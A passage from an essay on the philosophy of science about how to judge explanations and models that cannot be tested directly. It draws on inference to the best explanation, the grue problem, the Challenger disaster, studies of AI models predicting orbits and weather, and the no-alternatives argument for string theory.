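where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. This looks very like Akaike's score, which also rewards fit and penalises complexity. It also makes Deutsch's test less independent of predictive success than it first appears, because people can measure accuracy only on cases where they know the outcome.

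Deutsch judges an explanation by how hard it is to vary. A commenter on *The Worldview of David Deutsch* objects that this is only a kind of simplicity, and that Deutsch hasn't explained why simplicity should be a sign of truth. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely hard to vary, and it was still wrong. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried to account for Mercury's orbit by changing the 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to about 2.00000016, which worked for Mercury but not for the moon. Deutsch's test is better at exposing bad explanations than at showing that a good one is true.

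### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's best-known objection is that people can only choose among the explanations they have thought of, so their choice may be "the best of a bad lot". Astronomers trying to explain Mercury's orbit could consider an unseen planet, a ring of small bodies, a heavier Venus or Hall's adjustment, but nobody before Einstein could consider curved spacetime.

The objection can be put in numbers. The probability that the best available explanation is true equals the probability that the known explanations include the true one, multiplied by the probability that the best one is true if they do. Suppose a scientist is 50 per cent sure that the known explanations include the true one, and 80 per cent sure that, if they do, it is the best one. The best explanation then has a 40 per cent chance of being true, so it is more likely to be false.

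Lipton replied that we can always complete the list of candidate explanations by comparing a hypothesis with its own denial. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, thinks this fails because almost any explanation would beat its denial. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was a break-in" explains them, but "there was no break-in" explains nothing.

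Lipton also argued that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were mostly true. Since those background theories had themselves ranked highest earlier, he concluded that scientists must be fairly good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén replies that Lipton uses "reliably" in two senses. Scientists may be good at ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, but misleading evidence can strongly support a false theory. Ranking theories by how close they are to the truth would require true background theories, but scientists have no direct way of doing it.

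Schupbach replies that nobody should blame a form of reasoning for the poor material people put into it, since a valid deduction from false premises can also have a false conclusion. Dellsén answers with the case of someone who hears scratching and small footsteps in the wall and finds some cheese missing. This person has considered only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so the premises are true, but the conclusion that it was a prank is still very improbable because it was probably a mouse.

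A more promising reply, which Stathis Psillos made in 1996, is that background knowledge narrows the list of explanations before anyone compares them. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) answered in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the inference would still be compelling only if we had some special talent for hitting on the right hypothesis. Cabrera thinks that if we distrust all our background knowledge, every other method of learning from evidence fails too. That seems fair, but people in a new field can doubt that their list is complete without doubting everything else they know.

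Other defenders change the rule. Lipton required the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals, though there is no agreed standard for "good enough". Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others. That conclusion is safer but not much help in deciding whether to bury uranium. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only when people have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, a condition normally met late in an inquiry.

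Davey's condition is the most useful of these for untestable models. Chemists have studied copper corrosion for a long time and have a fairly good idea of what can cause it, whereas people modelling something unprecedented may not know what they have left out. (Some physicists argue that a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives is itself evidence for a theory.)

### Why detailed stories are persuasive

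People often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a study of 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul the year before. They asked half the forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the rest for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47 per cent, for the invasion and suspension together. The combination seemed more probable because the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

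In their most famous problem, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second. Critics reply that some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, and that people make fewer mistakes when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. The forecasters' mistake is harder to explain this way, because each forecaster saw only one version.

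Long arguments can be deceptive for the same reason. Suppose a safety argument has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. Every step looks solid, but if they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A defender of the argument can reply that the steps may not be independent. The probability that they are all right is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones are right. If the first of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right and each later one has a 98 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole argument has about a 75 per cent chance. If a single assumption with a 90 per cent chance of being right determines whether all ten steps are right, the figure is 90 per cent. But dependence can also lower the figure. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance but are related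 so that exactly one is wrong in every case, the argument has no chance of being right.

A conclusion is also more likely to be true if several independent arguments support it. If three independent ten-step arguments each have a 35 per cent chance of being sound, there is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one is. In the same way, a canister leak can be likely even when each ten-step route to it is improbable. Water, ice, earthquakes and future drilling could each cause a leak in several ways, so an engineer who shows that a critic's particular story is improbable still has to account for all the other routes, including any that nobody has thought of.

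### Feeling that one understands

A plausible explanation can also make people think they understand more than they do. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

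*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Scientists can make a similar mistake about their models. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) describe a dice problem that Samuel Pepys put to Isaac Newton in the 1690s. Pepys asked which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first, with a chance of about 67 per cent, but his verbal explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

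Shiffrin and colleagues think models that predict well make illusions of understanding worse, because people take the accuracy as a sign that they understand the causes. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends writing models down formally and publishing predictions before collecting the data. Any model can be written down formally, and doing so exposes gaps in a scientist's understanding, roughly as Rozenblit and Keil's writing task did for people who thought they understood zips. Publishing predictions first helps only where data will later be available to test them.

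### Mechanisms in medicine

A mechanism can be plausible and partly right and still lead doctors to the wrong treatment. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so in the 1980s many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs. Researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to continue with the drug and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients taking the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 taking the placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as the explanation required, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances. Doctors could not tell from the suppression of extra beats how much this other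 effect would matter.

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated. A correlation might be due to chance or a third factor, and a mechanism makes those explanations less likely. But a mechanism without a correlation may be too weak to matter, or another mechanism may cancel it out, which is roughly what went wrong before CAST.

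Russo and Williamson use Semmelweis as an example. His figures were striking, but many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because he had no accepted account of how matter from corpses could cause childbed fever. The germ theory later supplied one. The example also shows that the Russo–Williamson thesis can do harm, since mothers went on dying while doctors waited for a mechanism. Critics add that doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before John Vane discovered how it works in 1971. Defenders can answer that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a detailed account of it. That reading makes the thesis more reasonable, but also easier to satisfy.

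If Russo and Williamson's standard also applied to a repository, the known chemistry of corrosion would make the model more credible but would not establish its long-term prediction, because engineers can measure correlations only for the repository's parts and its early years.

### Simulations that look right

Social scientists have even less to go on, because they often lack both well-established mechanisms and successful predictions. Bruce Edmonds, who builds simulations of societies, complained in 2010 about models that fit known data only loosely and contain many assumptions "justified solely in terms of their surface plausibility to the modeler". He did not think such models could advance social science.

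Hofmann (2015), in *Reasoning Beyond Predictive Validity*, largely accepts this as a point about science but thinks it is too strict for practical decisions. He works on military simulations, where commanders must act before anyone can validate a model of the battle. He agrees that a plausible simulation is extremely weak confirmation that a plan will work. Its best use is to reveal possibilities planners had missed, since it is easier to recognise a plausible scenario than to think of one. If a plan fails in a simulation even under favourable assumptions, planners also have some reason to expect worse in reality. Hofmann's approach is sensible, but it depends on experts to recognise which scenarios are plausible, and he admits that they sometimes reject possible scenarios and accept impossible ones.

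The philosopher Alisa Bokulich, writing about landscapes rather than societies, offers a different defence of models that predict poorly. She argues that scientists often need one model to explain something and another to predict it, and that they should not demand the same numerical accuracy from both. One of her examples is a simple model of braided rivers, which split into many channels that keep rejoining. Brad Murray and Chris Paola built it in 1994 by dividing a slope into cells and letting water carry sediment downhill from one cell to the next. They left out most of the physics of flowing water, but the channels still split and rejoined much as real ones do.

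Bokulich thinks such a model should be tested for robustness, by checking whether its result holds when the simplifying assumptions change. The braiding persists under many rules for moving sediment, as long as a stronger flow carries disproportionately more of it. This is good evidence that the omitted details are not needed to explain braiding, and much better support than surface plausibility. It is still weaker than a successful prediction, because all the versions may share a false assumption that nobody thought to change. An engineer could use the model to understand why a river braids, but would need another model to decide where to put a bridge's piers.

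## Does success on tested cases carry over to untested ones?

Suppose the engineer placing those piers has two models of how deeply a flood will dig into the riverbed around them. A layer of coarse gravel covers the bed and protects the sand underneath. Both models match every flood of the past fifty years equally well. For a flood twice as large as any on record, model A predicts a hole three metres deep. Model B assumes that the current would strip away the gravel and reach the sand, so it predicts a hole nine metres deep, which is deeper than the piers' six metres.

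The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the two corrosion models that made the same predictions for the first ten years, so the measurements cannot help the engineer choose between A and B. If A seemed four times as likely as B before the measurements, it should still seem four times as likely afterward.

The measurements are still useful, because they count against other models. Suppose the engineer began by giving A a 40 per cent chance and B 10 per cent, and left 50 per cent for models that make the measurements a hundred times less probable than A and B do. After the measurements, A has a 79 per cent chance, B has 20 per cent, and the rest share 1 per cent. Fifty years of success have nearly doubled the probability of A, but they have done the same for B, the model that predicts the bridge will fall down, so the engineer needs some other reason to prefer A.

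### Emeralds and gravel

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that every successful model has a rival like B. His example uses an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen date, say 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit all the observations, but they imply different colours for the first emerald that a miner digs up in 2050.

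Many people reply that "grue" is a contrived word with a date in its definition. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before 2050, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2050, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the word with a date in its definition. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. But those predictions would have succeeded equally well with "grue", so his solution seems to rest on which words people happened to choose. Richard Swinburne gave a better reason to treat the words differently, which is that we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue.

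Machine learning has its own version of the problem, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a program learns the answers to seven of ten yes-or-no questions and has to guess the other three. If all eight possible sets of answers to those three are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one and a half right on average, however well it did on the first seven. A method can do better only if some sets of answers are more likely than others and it favours those.

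Model B is a more serious rival than grue because engineers know why gravel gives way when a current is strong enough, while there is no known reason why 2050 should matter to emeralds. Knowing how something works helps people ignore most of the endless rivals with the same record and notice the few that could be right.

### Where do the assumptions hold?

The economist Thomas Mayer used a similar idea to amend Friedman's rule that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not its assumptions. Mayer accepted the rule for cases where economists can test the predictions. But a theory works only within a certain domain, and people often have to decide whether an untested case falls within that domain. Mayer said they should then check whether the theory's assumptions fit the new case as closely as they fit the cases where the theory succeeded.

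A theory can predict well in tested cases without its assumptions being true. The theory that firms maximise profit may work well for bakeries, because those that stray too far from maximising profit close. Even with a good record on bakeries, the theory would be risky to apply to a state railway that the government will never allow to close. Similarly, if Friedman's billiard player had learned by practising on level tables, he would probably miss on a slightly tilted table aboard a ship, even though the equations of motion would still give the right shot.

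Ignoring Mayer's question can be disastrous. By January 1986 NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The coldest launch had been at about 12°C, and the forecast for *Challenger*'s was far colder. Engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised NASA to wait, partly because cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. Managers overruled them, the shuttle took off at about 2°C, a seal failed and all seven people on board died. The earlier successes had depended on rubber springy enough to close a gap, and even then hot gas had damaged some of the rings. The physicist Richard Feynman later demonstrated the problem at a public hearing by clamping a piece of the rubber and dipping it in iced water.

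Mayer's test works only if someone knows which assumptions matter. A shuttle launch in January differed from earlier ones in many ways, most of them harmless. The engineers singled out temperature because they knew how the seals worked.

### From rats to people

Toxicologists have to make this kind of judgement whenever they use animals to predict a chemical's effects on people. Aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize, causes liver cancer in rats at low doses, but adult mice can resist much higher doses. Toxicologists can't tell from the number of animals that fell ill whether people are more like rats or mice.

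Knowing the mechanism helps in judging whether a result will carry over to an untested case. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a reactive substance that sticks to DNA and causes mutations. Mice have another enzyme that quickly neutralises this substance, but rats have much less of that protection. If toxicologists knew that human livers worked like rat livers, they could expect aflatoxin to cause cancer in people too.

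The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the problem with this reasoning the extrapolator's circle. To use rats as a guide to people, toxicologists must know that the mechanism is the same in both, but if they already knew how it worked in people, they would not need the rats.

Steel answers that researchers need to know only part of the human mechanism. They can work out the whole chain of steps in rats, then compare rats with people at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. Late steps are especially useful because an earlier difference can usually affect the result only by changing what happens later. In this case, researchers could measure how well human liver tissue neutralises the reactive substance, and look for fragments of damaged DNA in the urine of people who had eaten mouldy food. People turned out to be more like rats. The researchers could establish this without knowing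 every step in between or giving volunteers the poison.

Success on tested cases can fail to carry over even when the untested cases seem alike in the relevant way. In 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody meant to stimulate part of the immune system, at one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated. The antibody targets a protein on the surface of immune cells, and the developers had found that the part it attaches to was the same in monkeys and people. All six men became critically ill within hours. Researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries the protein in people but not in those monkeys. They also reproduced the reaction with human blood cells in a dish, so a step after attachment could have been tested before anyone took the drug.

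Steel's method also needs some access to the target. Toxicologists could study people who had already eaten aflatoxin, but engineers cannot sample a 50,000-year-old repository. They can compare only the early steps, or a smaller system that they think works the same way.

### A network that could predict orbits

Nobody writes down the assumptions of a trained neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary orbits for this purpose because physicists already know the right answer. Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to tides and falling apples. It gives the force between two bodies as

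F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would not move.

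They then looked for signs of Newton's law. If the network had learned something like it, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. They trained it on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. Five samples of those answers produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three left out distance, and one of those made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

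The researchers used a control to check that the test could be passed. They gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it copied its answers from the most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law from those answers in all five samples.

Some of what networks learn does carry over. In a parallel experiment with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves, then tested it on a new task, judging which player had more pieces. It was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network without the earlier training. But when they trained other networks to reconstruct the board, these often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves right. They seemed to have learned roughly as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

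A follow-up partly supports the objection that the orbit network failed because of how the researchers built it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn from scratch which labels were neighbours. They used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the network would learn to handle its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

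When the network was given 100 past positions, researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, they could read the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's position and velocity, which determine where it goes next. The network given 100 positions, which resembled Kepler's approach, made better long-range predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to small errors. Someone choosing between the two networks by their predictive records would therefore have picked the one that represented Newton's forces less accurately.

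Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newton-like network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. That is plausible, but they have not shown it. Being able to read forces from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses them.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, which examined whether the network FourCastNet could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. FourCastNet learns from past weather to predict the weather six hours ahead, and it contains no equations of physics. It forecasts several days ahead by feeding its own predictions back in as input.

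They trained some copies on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For others, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this roughly meant removing all cyclones of Category 3 or above. It also took out a quarter of the data, so they trained a third group with a random quarter missing but all the strong storms left in. A fourth group was missing only the strong storms in the North Atlantic, and a fifth only those in the western Pacific. They trained five copies of each kind, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

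The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical. In almost all the forecasts from copies trained on strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5. In every forecast from the copies trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 for all five days. These copies predicted weakening even when the researchers started them from a moment when a storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data. Forecasters relying on them would have expected a moderate storm instead of a devastating one.

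This did not show up in the usual scores. The copies trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They even predicted the paths of Category 5 cyclones about as well, but could not adequately predict how strong those storms would become. Forecasters who had only the usual scores would be in the same position as the engineer with models A and B, as are AI developers who have tried a system only in staged situations.

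FourCastNet did better when its training data included strong storms from other regions. Copies trained without the strong Atlantic storms still predicted that Atlantic cyclones would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and the same was true of the western Pacific. They were less accurate than copies trained on all the data, although they did about as well for 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones. Training on other storms seems to help only if those storms work in the same way as the ones being predicted. All the copies were trained on storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but this did not help with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses.

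In a real cyclone, the wind around the centre and the differences in pressure balance each other in a way that physicists can calculate. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. Checking for the balance would therefore not have shown which copies of the model to trust, which is a difficulty for people who would rather judge a model by its explanations.

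### Record-breaking weather

Later studies disagree about how widely this failure applies. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage for record-breaking events. The largest test they describe, by Zhang and colleagues, covered about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. Three AI models mostly beat the European Centre's physical model on weather in general but did worse on the records. The AI models tended to predict values that were too mild, especially when a record was broken by a wide margin.

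Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, think this is weaker evidence than it looks. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, which tends to be close to the average of what might happen. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, so the best single forecast is 40°C. If researchers look only at the days that reached 42°C, even this forecast will seem two degrees too low. A fairer test uses models that give a range of possibilities, and includes days when no record was broken.

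They compared four such AI models with the European Centre's equivalent physical model on the weather of 2022. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34 per cent better on record heat and 55 to 62 per cent better on heat far beyond the old record. They also did better on record cold, but their results for wind were mixed. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations.

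However, only 28 observations in Van Velthoven and colleagues' data went that far beyond the old heat record. The physical model had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, so the AI models did better mainly by giving fewer false alarms. On those 28 observations, three of the four AI models did worse than the physical model. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is not much evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat.

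Newer AI models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared forecasts for 41 storms from 2025 and found that the best AI model predicted a storm's location better than the physical model for about 90 per cent of them. The AI model still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

These successes are compatible with what Sun and colleagues found, because weather that sets a record in one place may be ordinary in another. In 2024, two AI models predicted extreme rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest amount for that region in their training data. According to Messori and colleagues, a later study by Sun's group attributed this to similar storms elsewhere in the data. To find out whether the newer models can predict a storm unlike any in their training data,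 researchers would have to remove the similar storms from that data and retrain the models.

### Testing the reason as well as the record

The bridge engineer can also test the models before the great flood. Models A and B agree about every past flood but disagree about whether this gravel would stay put in a much faster current. A day spent testing some of it in a laboratory channel could teach the engineer more about the great flood than another fifty years of ordinary floods. Suppose the gravel has a 90 per cent chance of staying put in the channel if A is right, and a 15 per cent chance if B is right. If it stays, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the odds in favour of A rise from 4:1 to 24:1. If it moves, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.85, or about 0.12, and B becomes about twice as likely as A.

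A record of success therefore supports an untested prediction only if there is some account of why that success should carry over to the new case. The account must be more than plausible, since people who believe B have a plausible account too. It must have consequences of its own that can be checked. If the orbit network had learned Newton's law, for example, it should have been able to predict forces, but it could not. FourCastNet did fairly well when trained without Atlantic cyclones, as it should have if it could learn about them from Pacific ones.

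The laboratory result may not carry over to the river, because water swirls around a bridge pier in ways that a small channel may not reproduce. The engineer can narrow the gap between the test and the real case by putting a model pier in the channel, but some gap will always remain. Nor could any experiment today rule out that gravel will stay put until 2050 and then start to behave differently. Engineers ignore that possibility because nothing they know about gravel suggests it, and no record of past floods could give them a better reason to ignore it.

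## Can a theory be confirmed without any test?

According to string theory, every particle is a tiny vibrating string in a space with extra dimensions curled up too small to see. A direct test would need energies many powers of ten beyond the reach of any particle accelerator. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* explains that the theory also has something like 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, each with the extra dimensions arranged differently. Nobody knows which of them, if any, describes our universe.

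Many physicists have trusted string theory anyway, partly because it might combine gravity with the other forces. Joe Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5 per cent. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a different theory of gravity, quotes that figure with an exclamation mark in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016).

### Dawid's three arguments

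The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks that some trust in an untested theory can be reasonable. Two of his three arguments in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) are that physicists have looked hard for another theory that would do the same job and found none, and that the theory explains things nobody designed it to explain. For example, physicists first developed string theory to explain the force that holds atomic nuclei together. It failed at that but turned out to include gravity. Physicists later used it to derive a formula for the entropy of certain black holes, matching one they had already derived another way.

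Dawid's remaining argument is that earlier theories in the same field, with the same advantages, tended to pass their tests. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident of the general mechanism, though not of any detailed version of it, because they could find no other explanation that fitted the data. Experimenters found a Higgs particle in 2012.

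Dawid calls this non-empirical confirmation. The name is slightly misleading, since all three arguments start from observations, though of how research has gone rather than of anything string theory predicts. He doesn't count a theory's elegance or a famous physicist's gut feeling, because nobody can measure them properly and no observation connects them with success.

The three arguments work together because they all concern how many theories could solve the problem. If very few could, a long search for alternatives would probably fail, and physicists who found a theory that fitted the data would often have found the right one. Each theory would also have to solve several problems. If there were only two possible theories for ten problems, each would have to solve five on average. With hundreds of possible theories, there would be no reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve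 another.

Dawid calls a theory "right" if it is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a stated range, such as up to a certain energy. Newton's theory of gravity is viable for building bridges even though it is false. Viability is a sensible standard for anyone who needs a prediction rather than the whole truth, provided the prediction falls within the stated range.

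### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that failing to find an alternative to a theory can make it more probable. They consider whether the theory is adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations, and whether scientists have found an alternative. An alternative must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. A theory that differs only in a detail, such as the value of one parameter, doesn't count. The proof also allows for the difficulty of the problem, including the scientists' cleverness and resources.

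It rests on five assumptions:

1. If we already knew how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists had found none would not change our view of whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
3. Scientists are never more likely to fail when there are more alternatives to find, and never less likely to fail when the problem is harder.
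4. The theory is never more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives.
5. At least two different numbers of alternatives are possible such that, with the smaller number, the theory is more likely to be adequate and (for some level of difficulty) the search is more likely to fail.

Let *T* mean that the theory is adequate and *F* that scientists have failed to find an alternative. Let *yᵢ* be the probability that exactly *i* alternatives exist, *tᵢ* the probability that the theory is adequate if so, and *fᵢ* the probability that the search fails if so, averaged over levels of difficulty. The proof then comes down to

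P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ),

where the sum covers every pair of numbers with *i* smaller than *k*. Neither bracket can be negative, and for at least one pair both are positive. The total is therefore positive, so *P(T | F)* is greater than *P(T)*. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

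The theorem doesn't imply that the increase is large. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a theory has no rivals. If it has none, she gives it a 90 per cent chance of being adequate, and if it has some, 10 per cent. Her overall confidence in the theory is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Her colleagues then search for rivals and find none. This was certain to happen if there were none, and she thinks it had a 30 per cent chance of happening if there were some. By Bayes's rule, the probability that there are no rivals rises to

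0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27,

and her confidence in the theory rises to

0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32.

But perhaps the mathematics is so hard, or so few people have looked, that the search had a 95 per cent chance of finding no rivals even if some existed. Her confidence then rises only from 18 per cent to 18.4 per cent.

She may not know which of these figures is right. If she thinks they are equally likely, the failed search raises her confidence in the theory to 22 per cent, but it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 per cent to 72 per cent. Dawid and colleagues accept that a scientist can learn more about the problem than about the theory, as she does here, and that this weakens their argument.

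Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase in the theory's probability. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful research field. That may be true of particle physics, but it makes the argument depend on the field's earlier successes. Other critics question the assumptions. For example, a hard problem might also have more possible solutions, which would break the second assumption. Herzberg (2014) proved a more general version of the theorem to deal with this. Van Basshuysen (2015) thinks the proof begs the question and could not persuade an empiricist who wasn't already convinced.

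### What counts as a rival?

It is also hard to say what would count as an alternative to string theory. Rovelli points out that a theory has no alternatives only under certain assumptions, which may be false. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, his own approach, also consider their theory the only option, but under different assumptions. Dawid answers that loop quantum gravity is not a true rival because it doesn't try to unify all the forces, and Cabrera finds this reasonable. But the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk, in *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), suggest that gravity may be different from the other forces, in which case the search for a single theory of all four was a mistake from the start. Physicists might then have no reason to believe string theory, even if it has no rivals.

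Ellis and Silk's more basic complaint is that a theory must be testable to count as science. They accuse Dawid of "moving the goalposts" and ask what observation would persuade a theory's supporters to give it up. They also worry that pseudoscientists will claim the same exemption from testing.

Some of this dispute is about the word "confirm". Physicists usually use it to mean that a theory has been established beyond reasonable doubt, while Bayesian philosophers mean only that its probability has risen, so even the rise from 18 to 18.4 per cent would count. Dawid says that non-empirical arguments have never settled a question in any science and that he doesn't expect them to in physics.

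Dawid makes a better reply in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference. In the late 1990s, two teams studying exploding stars found a pattern of brightness which suggested that the universe was expanding faster and faster. The measurements were clear, but it took several years to rule out other explanations well enough for most physicists to accept this one. They had to judge that no good alternative was left, which is the kind of reasoning Dawid defends. He argues that if this reasoning is legitimate for interpreting data, it must also have some value where there are no data.

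That seems right, but astronomers could also test the explanations they had thought of against new observations. String theorists can do this far less often, so their argument has to rest almost entirely on the step that was only part of the astronomers' case.

### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts that scientists are good at thinking of all the alternatives to a theory. He is concerned with alternatives they would have taken seriously had they thought of them, rather than contrived ones like "all emeralds are grue". He uses the history of science to support van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection.

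Charles Darwin, for example, thought that each part of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which gathered in the reproductive organs and grew into the same part of the child. Stanford argues that it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might both develop from the same inherited material. Similarly, the evidence that supported Aristotle's account of motion also supported Newton's, which nobody had yet conceived. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford thinks this has happened in almost every field and that we should expect it to be happening now. If he is right, the physicist in the example should assume that the chance of missing a rival, if there is one, is closer to 95 per cent than to 30.

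Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies that this chance varies from case to case. Suppose that only 20 per cent of a certain group of theories have no equally well-supported rival, but that scientists find a rival 90 per cent of the time when one exists. If they have found none for a particular theory, the chance that there is none is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

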